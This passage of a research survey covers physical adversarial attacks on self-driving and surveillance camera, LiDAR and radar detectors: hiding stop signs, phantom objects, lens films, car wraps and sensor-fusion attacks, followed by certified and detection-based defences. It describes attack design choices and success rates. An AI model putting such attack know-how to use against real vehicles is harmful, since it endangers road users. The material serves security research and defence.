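A stored position is of little use for a car or a pedestrian, which may have moved. For these, the software uses a tracker, which predicts where each known object will be in the next frame and matches new detections to the predictions. The tracker opens a track only after an object is detected in H frames in a row, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes a track only after R frames without a match, so that it doesn't lose an object the detector briefly misses.

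In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019; not the Jia and Lu of the 2022 sign attack) worked out how long an attacker has to fool the detector. At 30 frames a second, the settings recommended in the literature are H = 6 and R = 60. To erase an object that already has a track, an attacker has to blind the detector for 60 frames, or two seconds. A phantom has to appear in six frames in a row, or a fifth of a second, and its track then lasts for two seconds after the detections stop.

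Jia and colleagues convert the 60 frames into a required success rate of over 98 percent (59/60) and note that no existing attack came close. This conversion is loose because it ignores how the detector's errors are distributed over time. If they were independent from frame to frame, an attack with that rate would succeed for 60 frames in a row only about 36 percent of the time, but if they came in long runs, a much lower average rate would be enough. The figure also assumes that the track already exists, whereas a pattern that works from the moment an object comes into view only has to prevent H detections in a row.

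Working systems also delete tracks sooner than these settings suggest. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report that Baidu Apollo uses H = 4 and R = 6, and that Autoware, another open-source driving system, uses 3 and 5. With those values, creating a track and deleting one take nearly the same number of frames, so tracking favours phantoms far less than spatial memorization does. Jia and colleagues' attack redirects an existing track instead of erasing it, and needed only two to three frames on average.

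### Errors that come too late to matter

Wang, Luo and colleagues, several of whom were also on the team that tested the production cars, asked whether a car runs stop signs that an attack hides from its detector. They filmed printed signs from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often each detector missed them in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they randomly deleted the car's stop-sign detections at those rates and let a tracker, a route planner and speed and steering controllers respond. They tested five pairings of an attack with a detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs each, and the car never ran a stop sign.

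One of the five was the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues on YOLOv2, with a reported success rate of 71.2 percent. Most of that figure comes from signs the detector would have missed without the stickers. YOLOv2 found no unaltered signs beyond 20 metres, but the average counts the five of nine distance ranges beyond that point as successes for the attack. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would count as hidden 66 percent of the time. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

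More generally, the attacks failed because the patterns did not reliably hide the sign near the car's stopping distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 mph. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found the sign carrying Zhao and colleagues' pattern in 90.4 percent of frames, so the tracker registered it in time for the car to stop. That test used printed copies of the original images. In the later study of production cars, a newly computed version of the same attack hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 99.2 percent of frames at that distance. A pattern seems to lose much of its strength even when moved from one model to another of the same kind.

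Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how sign sizes are sampled when training a pattern. Earlier teams had sampled all sizes equally. But a car moving at constant speed records most of its frames far from the sign, where the sign looks small, and the frequency of each size s is proportional to 1/s². The team sampled sizes in that proportion. It also left out distances too short for the car to stop in, because detecting the sign there cannot prevent the violation. With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70 percent of runs on average.

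The redesigned version of the attack from *Fooling the Eyes* made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph, when it has to start braking about 20 metres away. At 25 mph the detector has longer to find the sign, and the car ran it only 10 percent of the time, even after a further adjustment to the pattern.

So a hiding attack does not always have to succeed at every moment. A car that detects the sign only five metres away can show it correctly on the dashboard but will not stop at the line. If each five-metre stretch counts as one moment, the rates for Zhao and colleagues' pattern in the memory test imply that it hides the sign over the full 30 metres 39 percent of the time. Leaving out the last 10 metres, roughly the distance needed to brake from 25 mph, raises this to 81 percent. A test that judges success by the dashboard, like the one on production cars, can therefore make a hiding attack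 look less dangerous than it is for a car that brakes by itself.

The simulation may also have underestimated the risk from the attack. It deleted detections at random, which leaves short, scattered gaps that a tracker bridges easily, whereas a real pattern probably succeeds and fails in longer stretches. The result of zero also depends on the settings. Across six combinations of tracker settings and braking strength, one of the older attacks caused violations in 18 percent of runs at 35 mph, and its redesigned version caused them in 98 percent.

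The older patterns were already dangerous for pedestrians. The team simulated a person wearing the T-shirt designed by Xu and colleagues and tested three YOLO versions at the same three speeds. The car hit the person in 47 percent of runs with the original pattern and in 82 percent with a redesigned one. The result of zero therefore applies only to stop signs and the patterns tested on them.

### Complete driving agents

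Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked whole driving programs, called agents, written by other researchers. The agents came from a public competition in the simulator CARLA. Each agent's neural network takes camera images as input and outputs either driving commands or waypoints, a short list of positions the car should pass through next. Ordinary software then turns waypoints into steering and acceleration. The attackers knew the network's parameters but not the rest of the program.

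These networks don't have to output a list of objects, so the attackers aimed at the car's movement directly. To stop the car, they computed a patch that minimised

Σ ‖(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖²

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the i-th waypoint and the car is at (0, 0). The sum is smallest when all the waypoints lie at the car itself, which means that it should stay where it is. For networks that output commands, they maximised braking instead. To make the car leave its lane, they used a loss that rewards a chosen speed and steering angle.

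The stopping patches worked on all three agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails. The steering patches misled the networks but still failed. On a straight road, one patch made TCP's network predict waypoints leading left into the opposite lane, but the car kept going straight. TCP has a rule that compares the waypoints with the next point on its satellite-navigation route and steers toward that point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched the rule off, the same patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT has a similar rule, but the attack failed even without it, probably because of how NEAT's controller converts waypoints into steering. TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30 percent of the simulated town.

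The rules checked where the car was going, but not whether it had a reason to stop. Causing a needless stop, the usual aim of a phantom attack, was therefore easier than sending the car somewhere it shouldn't go. The tests covered only two locations in one town, and the team displayed its patches without the simulator's lighting effects, which had bleached the colours. The agents date from 2021 and 2022, and the team knew of no deployed vehicle that used them.

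Some systems lack such a safeguard. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), small research cars used one camera to follow a road and had no other sensor to check it. False lane lines projected onto the floor made the cars steer far off course.

Newer driving models that reason in words before they act are also vulnerable to attacks on their planned trajectory. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop tests on two of them, in which each action changed what the model saw next. Trajectory attacks succeeded in 72 percent of cases on Alpamayo1 and 48 percent on its successor, Alpamayo1.5. Such tests remain uncommon. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving agents, notes that most earlier work examined one task or module at a time.

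### Why a second sensor helps

Cameras, LiDAR and radar fail in different ways, so a car that combines their data (sensor fusion) can check one sensor against another. A false cluster of LiDAR points matches no visible object, so *Seeing is Deceiving* proposes flagging any LiDAR detection that the camera does not confirm. A thermal camera can make a similar check, because a phantom gives off no heat.

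Sensors can disagree without an attack. A reflective road sign can be obvious in a camera image yet return few usable points to a LiDAR. The software therefore needs a rule for accepting an object when the sensors disagree, and that rule determines which attack becomes harder.

| Rule for accepting an object | To hide a real object | To create a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | Fool every sensor | Fool one sensor |
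| All sensors must agree | Fool one sensor | Fool every sensor |

A second sensor thus makes one attack goal harder to achieve but the other easier. The "better safe than sorry" policy that Nassi saw in the Tesla is close to the first rule, under which phantom attacks remain easy. A system can use confidence scores from each sensor to compromise between the two rules, but the trade-off remains.

The table describes late fusion, in which each sensor's software produces its own list of objects and a later step matches the lists. In early fusion, a single network receives the combined data before any objects have been detected. No explicit rule resolves conflicts between sensors, so the result depends on the network's training, and one sensor may dominate. The review by Khan and colleagues includes a study in which an attack on the camera alone hid objects from networks that also used LiDAR.

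An attacker can also make a false signal in one sensor match a real object detected by the other. A camera shows a car's direction much better than its distance. In a frustum attack, the attacker adds LiDAR points at a false distance along the line of sight to a real car. The camera shows a car in that direction, so the two sensors seem to agree.

Khan and colleagues found that 16 of their 48 studies turned to fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only seven studies attacked fused systems, and several of those manipulated only one sensor.

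### Deceiving two sensors at once

An object's shape affects both its laser echoes and its appearance in a camera image, so an attacker can adjust the shape until both the LiDAR and camera detectors miss the object. Khan and colleagues classify three multi-sensor attacks as hiding attacks. Those by Cao and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues target camera and LiDAR together, and the one by Zhu and colleagues also targets radar. In all three, the perturbation is a physical object, so the attacker does not have to synchronise any signals. Even a system that needs only one sensor to report an object is not protected, because no sensor reports it.

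Creating the same phantom in two sensors is harder, because the false image and the false points must appear in the same place at the same time. Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated this in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, using 400 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. They pasted a picture of a car or a pedestrian into the camera image and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead. They counted a phantom as a success if the perception model reported the right class near the intended position with a confidence above 0.5. This happened for 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5 percent overall.

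The experiment supports the general argument that a consistency check cannot reject consistent data, but it is weaker evidence about fusion in particular. The false objects came from real scenes in the same dataset, and a good detector should recognise a realistic car, so the 85.5 percent may mostly reflect how well the model detects ordinary objects. The perception model was also built around PointPillars, a network designed for LiDAR points alone. The 85.5 percent is for both insertions together, so it does not separate the camera's contribution from that of the LiDAR points.

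Khan and Hasan assumed that an attacker could produce both false signals perfectly, and did not build a transmitter or projector. Both signals are difficult to produce. Infrared light projected from a distance weakens and blurs, and car cameras may filter much of it out. Many newer LiDARs randomize their pulse timing, which makes false points hard to place precisely. The attacker would also have to estimate how the car's camera and LiDAR are mounted relative to each other, and keep the two signals aligned as the car moves. At 30 mph, a timing error of 50 milliseconds shifts one of them by about 70 centimetres, more than the width of a pedestrian.

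## What does each class assume about the attacker?

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. An attack's class determines much of its threat model, because the goal is the error the attacker wants and the placement determines most of what the attacker has to reach. For example, an attacker who sends matching signals into two sensors has to keep up with a moving car, while one who sticks a pattern to a stop sign doesn't need to be there when the car arrives.

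### The grid with an attack in each cell

The table gives one demonstrated attack for each possible combination of goal and placement, with the system it fooled. The boundary rules given earlier exclude three of the twelve combinations.

| Placement | Misclassification | Hiding | Phantom object |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the target | Shapira and colleagues: car reported as a bus (YOLOv5, toy cars) | Zhao and colleagues: stop sign missed (production car) | Impossible by definition |
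| On the sensor | Zolfi and colleagues: red light shown as green (Tesla) | Sato and colleagues: objects erased from a scan (several LiDARs) | Cao and colleagues: false obstacle (Apollo, in simulation) |
| Elsewhere in the frame | Brown and colleagues: "toaster" sticker (classifiers) | Lee and Kolter: printed patch (YOLOv3, webcam) | Mirrors that add objects to a LiDAR scan; none found for cameras |
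| Purpose-made object | Impossible by definition | Impossible by definition | Ma and colleagues: pictures read as signs (production cars) |

The mirrors are a debatable entry, because a mirror is also an object the attacker adds. But a LiDAR places every echo in the direction it sent the pulse, so the false object appears behind the mirror rather than at it. A camera pattern with the same effect would have to make a detector report an object where the image shows bare road. This might be possible, because distant context can influence a detector, but in the published tests the false boxes appeared on the patches themselves.

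The evidence is strongest for attacks that hide an object by placing the perturbation on it and for purpose-made phantoms, where printed patterns have fooled production cars. It is weakest for perturbations placed elsewhere in the frame. The "toaster" sticker fooled only classifiers, and Lee and Kolter reported no success rates for their printed patch.

### Access, presence and traces

Each placement requires a different kind of access. The entry "all that pass" in the next table is an upper limit, because a pattern affects only the systems whose model it fools.

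| Placement | What the attacker touches | Needed during the attack | Objects affected | Systems affected | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the target, printed | The object | Nothing | One | All that pass | The pattern |
| On the target, projected | Nothing | A light source nearby | One | All that pass while it is on | Nothing on the object |
| On the sensor, film | The lens | Nothing | Every object of a class | One | The film |
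| On the sensor, signal | Nothing | A transmitter aimed at the sensor | Those in the area attacked | Usually one | At most, the sensor's recordings |
| Elsewhere in the frame | A surface in view | Nothing | Possibly several | All that pass | The pattern |
| Purpose-made object | A place to put it | Nothing, or a display | One false object | All that pass | The object, or nothing after a brief display |

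An attacker can put up a printed pattern and leave, but Zimmer and colleagues point out that the pattern stays behind as visible evidence. An ordinary projector leaves nothing on the sign, but anyone nearby can see its light. Infrared light leaves nothing on the sign and is invisible to people. The attacker can hide its source near the sign, though a search during the attack could still find it. Sending a signal into the sensor is the most demanding option because the attacker has to keep the signal aimed at a moving vehicle.

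It is hard to use any of these methods without leaving some evidence, because a pattern can fool a camera only if it appears in the camera's picture. A recording will contain the pattern even if people at the roadside saw nothing, but it helps an investigator only if the car keeps it and someone thinks to look for a pattern.

### One sign or one lens

A sticker on a sign can affect every vehicle that passes, but only at that sign, whereas a film on a lens affects a single vehicle at every sign it passes.

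A sticker on a sign can expose many drivers to one error each, while a film on a car's camera lens exposes one driver to repeated errors. Suppose 5,000 vehicles pass a sign each day and 2 percent of them use a model that the sticker fools. Then 100 vehicles a day would misread that sign. If a car with a film on its lens passes 40 stop signs a day, it would miss about 17 of them at the 42 percent rate that Zolfi's team measured in front of a screen.

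A sticker on a stop sign and a film on a car's camera have to generalize in different ways. The attacker with the sticker cannot choose which vehicles come past, so the pattern has to transfer between detection models and cameras. But it only needs to work on one sign, which the attacker can photograph beforehand. The attacker with the film has chosen the car and may be able to find out which detection model it runs, but the film has to work on every stop sign at every distance. Unlike the sticker, the film also lies in front of everything else the camera sees, so it has to let the car detect other classes of object as usual. A driver may not notice one missed sign, but would probably notice if the car stopped detecting other vehicles.

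The attacker's main difficulty is getting access to the lens. Zolfi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get it through the supply chain, before the car reaches its owner. Each film affects only one vehicle, but an attacker in the supply chain could treat many lenses. Access may also be easier than it sounds. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack from a group in Munich that puts tape over a car's camera or LiDAR. The attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors are on the outside, and few owners check them for tape.

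A film on a fixed surveillance camera affects every person and car that passes it, while a pattern on one person or car is carried past every camera on the route.

### Attackers who hide themselves

Someone who wants to escape a surveillance camera is hiding themselves or their own car, so they need no access to anyone else's property, can cover as much of their clothing or car as they like, and can test the result at leisure. Attackers who hide a stop sign or another person's car have none of these advantages, but they can walk away from the evidence afterwards, which someone wearing a pattern cannot do.

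The two also differ in how often they have to succeed. A saboteur may need only one car to miss one sign, while a driver who wants to leave no record has to get past every camera, because a single detection puts the car in the database.

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a patterned shirt to protest against police cameras that recognise people and their behaviour. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a camera running YOLO stopped detecting Koebler as a person when he held the shirt in front of his body. Weckert can't say whether the shirt would work on the police cameras, because the police have not disclosed which model they use. He plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. According to Koebler, many older designs of this kind no longer work because surveillance systems have improved.

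Security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern to hide it from a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read number plates across the United States. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that he ran about 31 million tests before driving the car past a Flock camera at a hacking conference in August. The camera recorded the car but, by his account, did not classify it as one.

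Other results, published in September, were less favourable. Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90 percent confidence. Swearingen said that it saves a picture only at 75 percent or above, so the wrap had to bring the score below that. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team had covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. These are a few runs on one car, by or with the maker of the wrap, so they show that the effect is possible but give little evidence of how reliable it is.

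The wrap also makes the car very easy for people to recognise. Attacking only the number plate is less conspicuous. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves the plate readable to people but disrupts the software. The Blaze describes a project by the researcher Max Harari that puts a grey pattern on a frame around the plate, with the same aim. Since the pattern doesn't touch the plate, its placement counts as "elsewhere in the frame". The car can still be identified when its plate is hidden. Flock says its system can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage, roof rack and other details.

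A shirt that hides its wearer from surveillance cameras might also put them at risk when they cross a road, because many cameras use some version of YOLO. In nearly half of the runs of the driving simulation described earlier, cars with YOLO detectors hit a pedestrian who wore an adversarial T-shirt.

### Who gains from each error

Making a system miss an object helps people who want to go unseen and saboteurs who want a collision. Making it mislabel an object is useful only if the system treats the two classes differently and the attacker benefits from the difference. In the threat model of Shapira and colleagues, for example, a driver with no wish to cause an accident gets a green light sooner because the traffic light system classifies the car as a bus or an emergency vehicle.

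For road signs, Zimmer and colleagues consider a wrong label chosen by the attacker more harmful than hiding the sign. They class hiding as a disruption of service, whereas a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit might accelerate. The difference seems smaller than they suggest, because a car that misses the stop sign also crosses the junction without stopping. The wrong label adds danger only if the car speeds up. The difference matters more for speed limit signs, where hiding the sign may leave the car at its previous speed but a wrong label can change it.

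Phantoms suit an attacker who wants a vehicle to stop, such as a robber, a protester, a competitor of the company that runs it, or someone who hopes the car behind will hit it. Phantoms can also be used against surveillance. Koebler mentions shirts printed with meaningless number plates, meant to confuse plate readers. Each false plate makes the collected data less useful, even though the wearer hides nothing.

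### What the attacker has to know

An attack's goal and placement do not determine how much the attacker knows about the target system. In their review, Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks are mostly limited to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar rely on white-box assumptions. All four studies they cite as examples of black-box attacks concern cameras. They conclude that cameras are more practical to attack, and that attacks through physical objects are more accessible and scalable.

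This difference comes partly from the attacks themselves. A camera accepts light from any source at any time, so an attacker with a printed pattern doesn't need to know the sensor's timing. False LiDAR points and radar echoes have to match the timing or form of the sensor's own signal.

But this is knowledge of the sensor, and "white-box" normally means knowledge of the model's parameters. The review doesn't distinguish the two. It lists a LiDAR study by Sato and colleagues as white-box, but the removal attack they introduced requires neither the detector's parameters nor the timing of the next pulse. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from how the reviewers applied the labels.

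Research habits probably explain much of the rest. Anyone can download a dozen image detectors trained on similar photographs and easily test whether a pattern transfers between them. Khan and colleagues note that camera attacks rely on widely available datasets, while tests on real vehicles need closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive cars. They add that a group skilled in spoofing LiDAR may lack expertise in camera attacks, and that machine learning specialists may lack experience with hardware. They use these points to explain why so few studies attack several sensors at once, but the same obstacles would discourage black-box tests on LiDAR. A team that has just built a working laser attack has little incentive to make its task harder by giving up access to the model.

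However, the randomly reshaped objects that Modas and colleagues describe had little success against LiDAR when the attacker didn't know the model. Random search is a weak method, so a better test would be to compute the shape using one detector and try it on several others, as researchers routinely do with printed patterns.

"Black-box" also covers very different situations:

- The attacker of Zimmer and colleagues can submit pictures to the sign classifier and read its probabilities, for instance through a debugging interface in a car.
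- The attacker of Shapira and colleagues knows that the system runs one of several common models, and has a few minutes of video from its camera or a similar one.
- Weckert has no access to the police cameras' scores and does not know their model.

Only Weckert's position resembles that of most people outside a laboratory. Most transferred patterns failed in the test on production cars, which suggests that attacking from this position is much harder. So the many black-box results for cameras are better evidence that patterns transfer between research models than that a stranger could fool a particular product.

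### Why not just cover the sign?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) asks why an attacker would bother to compute an adversarial perturbation. Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Computing a pattern for the stop sign takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the cars' model. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down, none of which requires knowledge of machine learning. The cars would also fail to detect a fallen sign in any light and from any angle.

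They add that cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and some pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them. A car that is safe in these cases would also be safe when an attacker hides the sign. More generally, if an attacker can reach the same goal more easily without causing a labelling error, research on labelling errors may be missing what matters for that system's security.

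*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) mainly criticises the large body of work on defences against tiny changes to stored images. It found no convincing example of a real system whose attacker would need an altered image that nobody could distinguish from the original. This criticism applies less to physical attacks, because few of them depend on being invisible. The black and white stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) were plain to see, and they made a classifier misread a real stop sign in 84.8 percent of frames from a moving vehicle. Physical attacks still raise the question of whether an attacker would go to the effort.

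Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. A bag over a stop sign also affects human drivers, one of whom will soon report it. A sticker that looks like graffiti leaves the sign readable to people, so the road authority may not rush to remove it. The sticker can also be selective, since only cars with a vulnerable model misread the sign.

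Scale favours a computed pattern over covering a sign with a bag only where one perturbation affects many objects, as a film on a lens does. An attacker can print a pattern many times, but can also buy many bags, and a bag hides the sign from every model.

The effort has also fallen since 2018. Zimmer and colleagues report that their equipment costs less than 50 US dollars and takes tens of seconds to deploy. That weakens the point about expense, though a bag is still cheaper and doesn't depend on the weather.

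### Attacks outside research

There is no known case of anyone outside research using a computed pattern to make a vehicle miss an object, mislabel one or detect one that isn't there. The closest examples are the shirts, wraps and plate stickers of 2026, which target surveillance cameras and are known mainly from their makers' demonstrations.

People who want to stop self-driving cars or blind cameras have used simpler means. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls up in front of Waymo's driverless taxis, surrounds them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. The taxis stay put because their software treats cones as the edge of a closed area. He threw eggs at them on seven occasions in October 2026 alone. The district attorney's office did not press charges because the cars were undamaged. His motive is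 unclear, but his car is registered to a company that provides cars for drivers who work for Lyft, a competitor.

This attacks the vehicle's behaviour but is not an adversarial attack on its perception, because the cones are real and the vehicle detects them correctly.

Opponents of Flock's cameras have used equally direct methods. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Minnesota who stands at a busy road a few times a week and blocks a camera's view with a sign on a long pole. Others have damaged the cameras.

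The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has used a computed pattern. A camera that fails to detect a car may not save a picture of it, and after a crash an investigator could mistake a sticker for ordinary graffiti. But the public cases fit Gilmer and colleagues' prediction that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works.

### Where each side is right

The objection is strongest against attacks that hide a road sign, when the attacker wants one accident at one junction and doesn't care who else is affected. It also applies to attacks that turn one sign into another, because the attacker could put up a printed copy of the second sign instead. A computed pattern has an advantage only if human drivers must still read the original sign correctly, for example because the attacker wants the pattern to stay up for weeks.

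The argument that a simpler attack would work as well is much weaker when the target is the attacker's own car. Putting a bag over a car can't make a traffic light mistake it for a bus and still leave it drivable, so the label-switch patch has no obvious simple alternative. A covered number plate defeats every plate reader, but any police officer can see the cover, so a sticker that leaves the plate readable to people has a real advantage. The wrapped Yaris has no such advantage, because it attracts more attention than a covered plate would.

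The assumptions behind an attack on the sensor depend on whether the owner must stay unaware of it. An attacker who can reach a car's lens can also damage its tyres, or cover the lens with opaque tape, which blinds a camera more reliably than any pattern. An optimised film is worth the effort only if the attacker wants the car to keep driving and fail later, at a stop sign. An attacker who just wants to disable a fixed camera can block its view with a sign on a pole. Injecting phantom obstacles into a LiDAR is hard to justify, since a parked car blocks the road just as well, and the one clear benefit is that no object is left behind.

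An attacker who wants stealth might place the pattern elsewhere in the frame, because this can hide an object from the perception system without touching the object or blocking anyone's view of it. There is still too little evidence from physical tests to say whether this works well enough to be worth choosing.

Purpose-made phantoms differ in how long they last. An attacker who leaves a poster at the roadside for days could instead leave a real stop sign or traffic cone, which works on every car. A real object can't replace a stop sign that appears for half a second in a hacked billboard advertisement. The attacker can be in another country, and the sign is gone by the time the driver looks up.

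## Which defences work against which classes?

A defence has to address the error the attacker wants to cause. Software that recovers missed objects does not remove false detections, and software that searches for printed patterns will miss an ordinary picture of a pedestrian that the attacker projects. Papers often present a method as a defence against patches in general when it was tested against only one goal and one placement.

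*IPG* (2025), a paper on training models to resist patches, sorts defences into three families: certified defence, detection and removal, and robust training. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. Detection and removal finds the patch and erases it before the detector runs. Robust training adds attacked pictures to the training data, so its success depends on which attacks those pictures contain. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it nearly stopped the conspicuous road poster but was less effective against the disguised ones. Ideally the trainer would compute a new patch in every round, but *IPG* calls this impractical for detectors because a patch can be in so many places relative to the objects.

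### A proof that no patch can hide an object

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) showed how to prove, for one object at a time, that no single patch of a given size can hide it. The method runs an ordinary detector many times on the same picture, covering a different part each time.

The method draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. For each line, it masks one side of the picture and runs the detector on the other, then swaps the sides. This makes 120 masked pictures. Suppose a picture is 620 pixels wide, so the vertical lines are 20 pixels apart. A stop sign extends from pixel 200 to 400, with a patch from 310 to 350. Masking everything to the right of the line at 300 covers the whole patch and leaves the left half of the sign visible. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's position, shape or size, because the same set of masks covers a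 patch wherever it is.

The detector also runs on the full picture. Without an attack, it finds the sign there and finds parts of it again in many masked pictures, so the method has to remove duplicates. Intersection over union is a poor test for this, since a box around half a sign scores only 0.5 against the box around all of it. Xiang and colleagues used intersection over area instead:

IoA(m, b) = (area shared by m and b) / (area of m)

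m is a box from a masked picture and b is a box from the full picture. The half-sign box lies entirely inside the full-sign box, so its value is 1. The method drops m if the value exceeds 0.6 and both boxes have the same label. It groups the remaining boxes, merges each group into one, and adds the results to the boxes from the full picture.

The proof considers one patch position at a time. In a masked picture that covers the patch completely, none of the attacker's pixels remain, so the detector's output is the same whatever the patch looks like. If the detector finds a box m there, the attacker can only try to have m dropped as a duplicate, by creating a false box in the full picture that covers more than 0.6 of m. But a box that covers so much of m also has to cover part of the real object g. The share of g that it covers is greater than

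(0.6 · area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

If m is exactly the left half of the stop sign, this is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Whether or not the attacker gets m dropped, the final list contains a stop-sign box that covers more than 30 percent of the sign. An object counts as certified only if this guarantee holds for every position the patch could take. Certified recall is the share of all real objects that are certified.

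By default, Xiang and colleagues accepted any overlap between the box and the object, however small. A certified object could still count as hidden under the usual rule of 0.5 intersection over union. The proof also needs the unaltered picture and the object's true position, so it gives a statistic about a set of test pictures and can't be used on the road to identify which of the objects ahead of a car the guarantee covers.

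### How much the guarantee depends on placement

The table gives certified recall in percent for a square patch that covers 1 percent of the picture. The pictures come from PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes, and the underlying detector uses a Swin Transformer. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence by Xiang and Mittal (2021), doesn't protect labels, so the middle column gives the fairer comparison.

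| Position of the patch | ObjectSeeker, label certified | ObjectSeeker, label ignored | DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0 | 70.8 | 31.2 |
| Close to it | 55.2 | 58.0 | 23.0 |
| Over it | 22.5 | 26.9 | 10.4 |

The detector was set to find 80 percent of objects in unaltered pictures, so 68.0 percent is most of what it could have achieved. "Far" means more than a tenth of the picture away, and "over" means that at least one patch pixel is inside the object's bounding box. The printed background that hid model aeroplanes therefore counts as "over" the planes here, although it never touched them.

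The guarantee against a patch anywhere in the picture is the same as for a patch over the object, because that is the hardest case. A defender who relies on the 68.0 percent figure has to assume that the attacker can't reach the object. That may hold for a sign on a high gantry, but it fails when someone puts a sticker on an ordinary stop sign or wears the pattern. In tests with another detector, YOLOR, increasing the patch from 1 to 10 percent of the picture lowers the figure for patches over the object but barely changes the figures for far and close patches.

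DetectorGuard gives a weaker guarantee, which is that it will either find part of the object or raise an alarm. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that examines only small windows, so a patch can affect the second network's output only near the patch. If the second network finds signs of an object where the detector reports none, the system raises an alarm and reports no objects. With the Swin detector, it raised this alarm on 3.6 percent of unaltered VOC pictures. At 30 frames a second, that would be about one false alarm a second, unless the system waited for several alarms in a row. The second network limits how far a patch can lower the evidence for an object but not how far a patch can raise it, so an attacker could probably trigger alarms on purpose.

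DetectorGuard's advantage is speed. It needs about twice the computation of an ordinary detector, whereas ObjectSeeker needs 120 extra runs. With eight graphics processors and other optimizations, Xiang and colleagues could process 25 frames a second.

Both guarantees assume a single patch. In a trial with two patches of half the size, ObjectSeeker with YOLOR certified 51.7 percent of objects against far patches and 5.1 percent against patches over the object. The trial used 200 pictures and checked only a small sample of the possible pairs of patch positions, so it does not prove these figures.

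### Why phantoms and lens films fall outside it

ObjectSeeker adds boxes to the detector's list and never deletes one that the detector found in the full picture, so it can recover a missed object but can't remove a phantom. Deleting boxes that disappear under a mask doesn't solve this, because masking a real stop sign makes its box disappear just as masking a phantom poster does.

DetectorGuard lets phantoms through for a different reason. Its second network misses many real objects, so Xiang and Mittal chose to trust any box that only the ordinary detector finds. They suggest adding a classifier to re-examine each box. It would reject a phantom whose box shows mostly background, but might accept one whose box is filled by the patch. They consider this acceptable because a patch has no correct label. But the most common kind of phantom, a poster that a car detects as a stop sign, fills its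 own box, so their argument would excuse accepting it.

ObjectSeeker only partly defends against misclassification. A false "bus" box can't displace a "car" box from a masked picture, because the method only compares boxes with the same label. A certified car therefore stays in the list as a car, but the false bus stays too, so the car is detected twice.

The method fails at the first step against a perturbation on the lens, because a mask would have to cover the entire picture to remove it. A film can put coloured blots across the whole view, and sound that disturbs the camera's stabiliser blurs every pixel.

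Two certified defences from 2025 address other goals, but neither produces bounding boxes. One of them, *PatchDEMUX* (2025), protects networks that list the classes present in a picture without locating them. Its tests include attacks that add false labels and attacks that remove true ones. The most favourable way of computing the guarantee raised certified average precision by about 8 points over the basic one. The guarantee was strongest against false labels, probably because false positives lower precision but leave recall unchanged. Of these methods, *PatchDEMUX* is the closest to a certified defence against phantom objects, but driving also requires each object's location.

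*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) covers defences that detect attacks meant to make image classifiers misclassify. It also tests several of these defences against patch attacks, comparing the share of cases where protection was proven with the share where it held. The two shares were close on ImageNet but further apart on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign pictures, so a certificate may understate the practical protection for signs.

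### Finding the patch and removing it

Methods without a proof often do better against known attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences on eleven detectors, using 94 types of patch. Its main results all concern patches that hide people. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised average precision for people from 30.7 percent to about 76 percent. PAD took roughly 30 seconds per picture, while NutNet took less than a tenth of a second.

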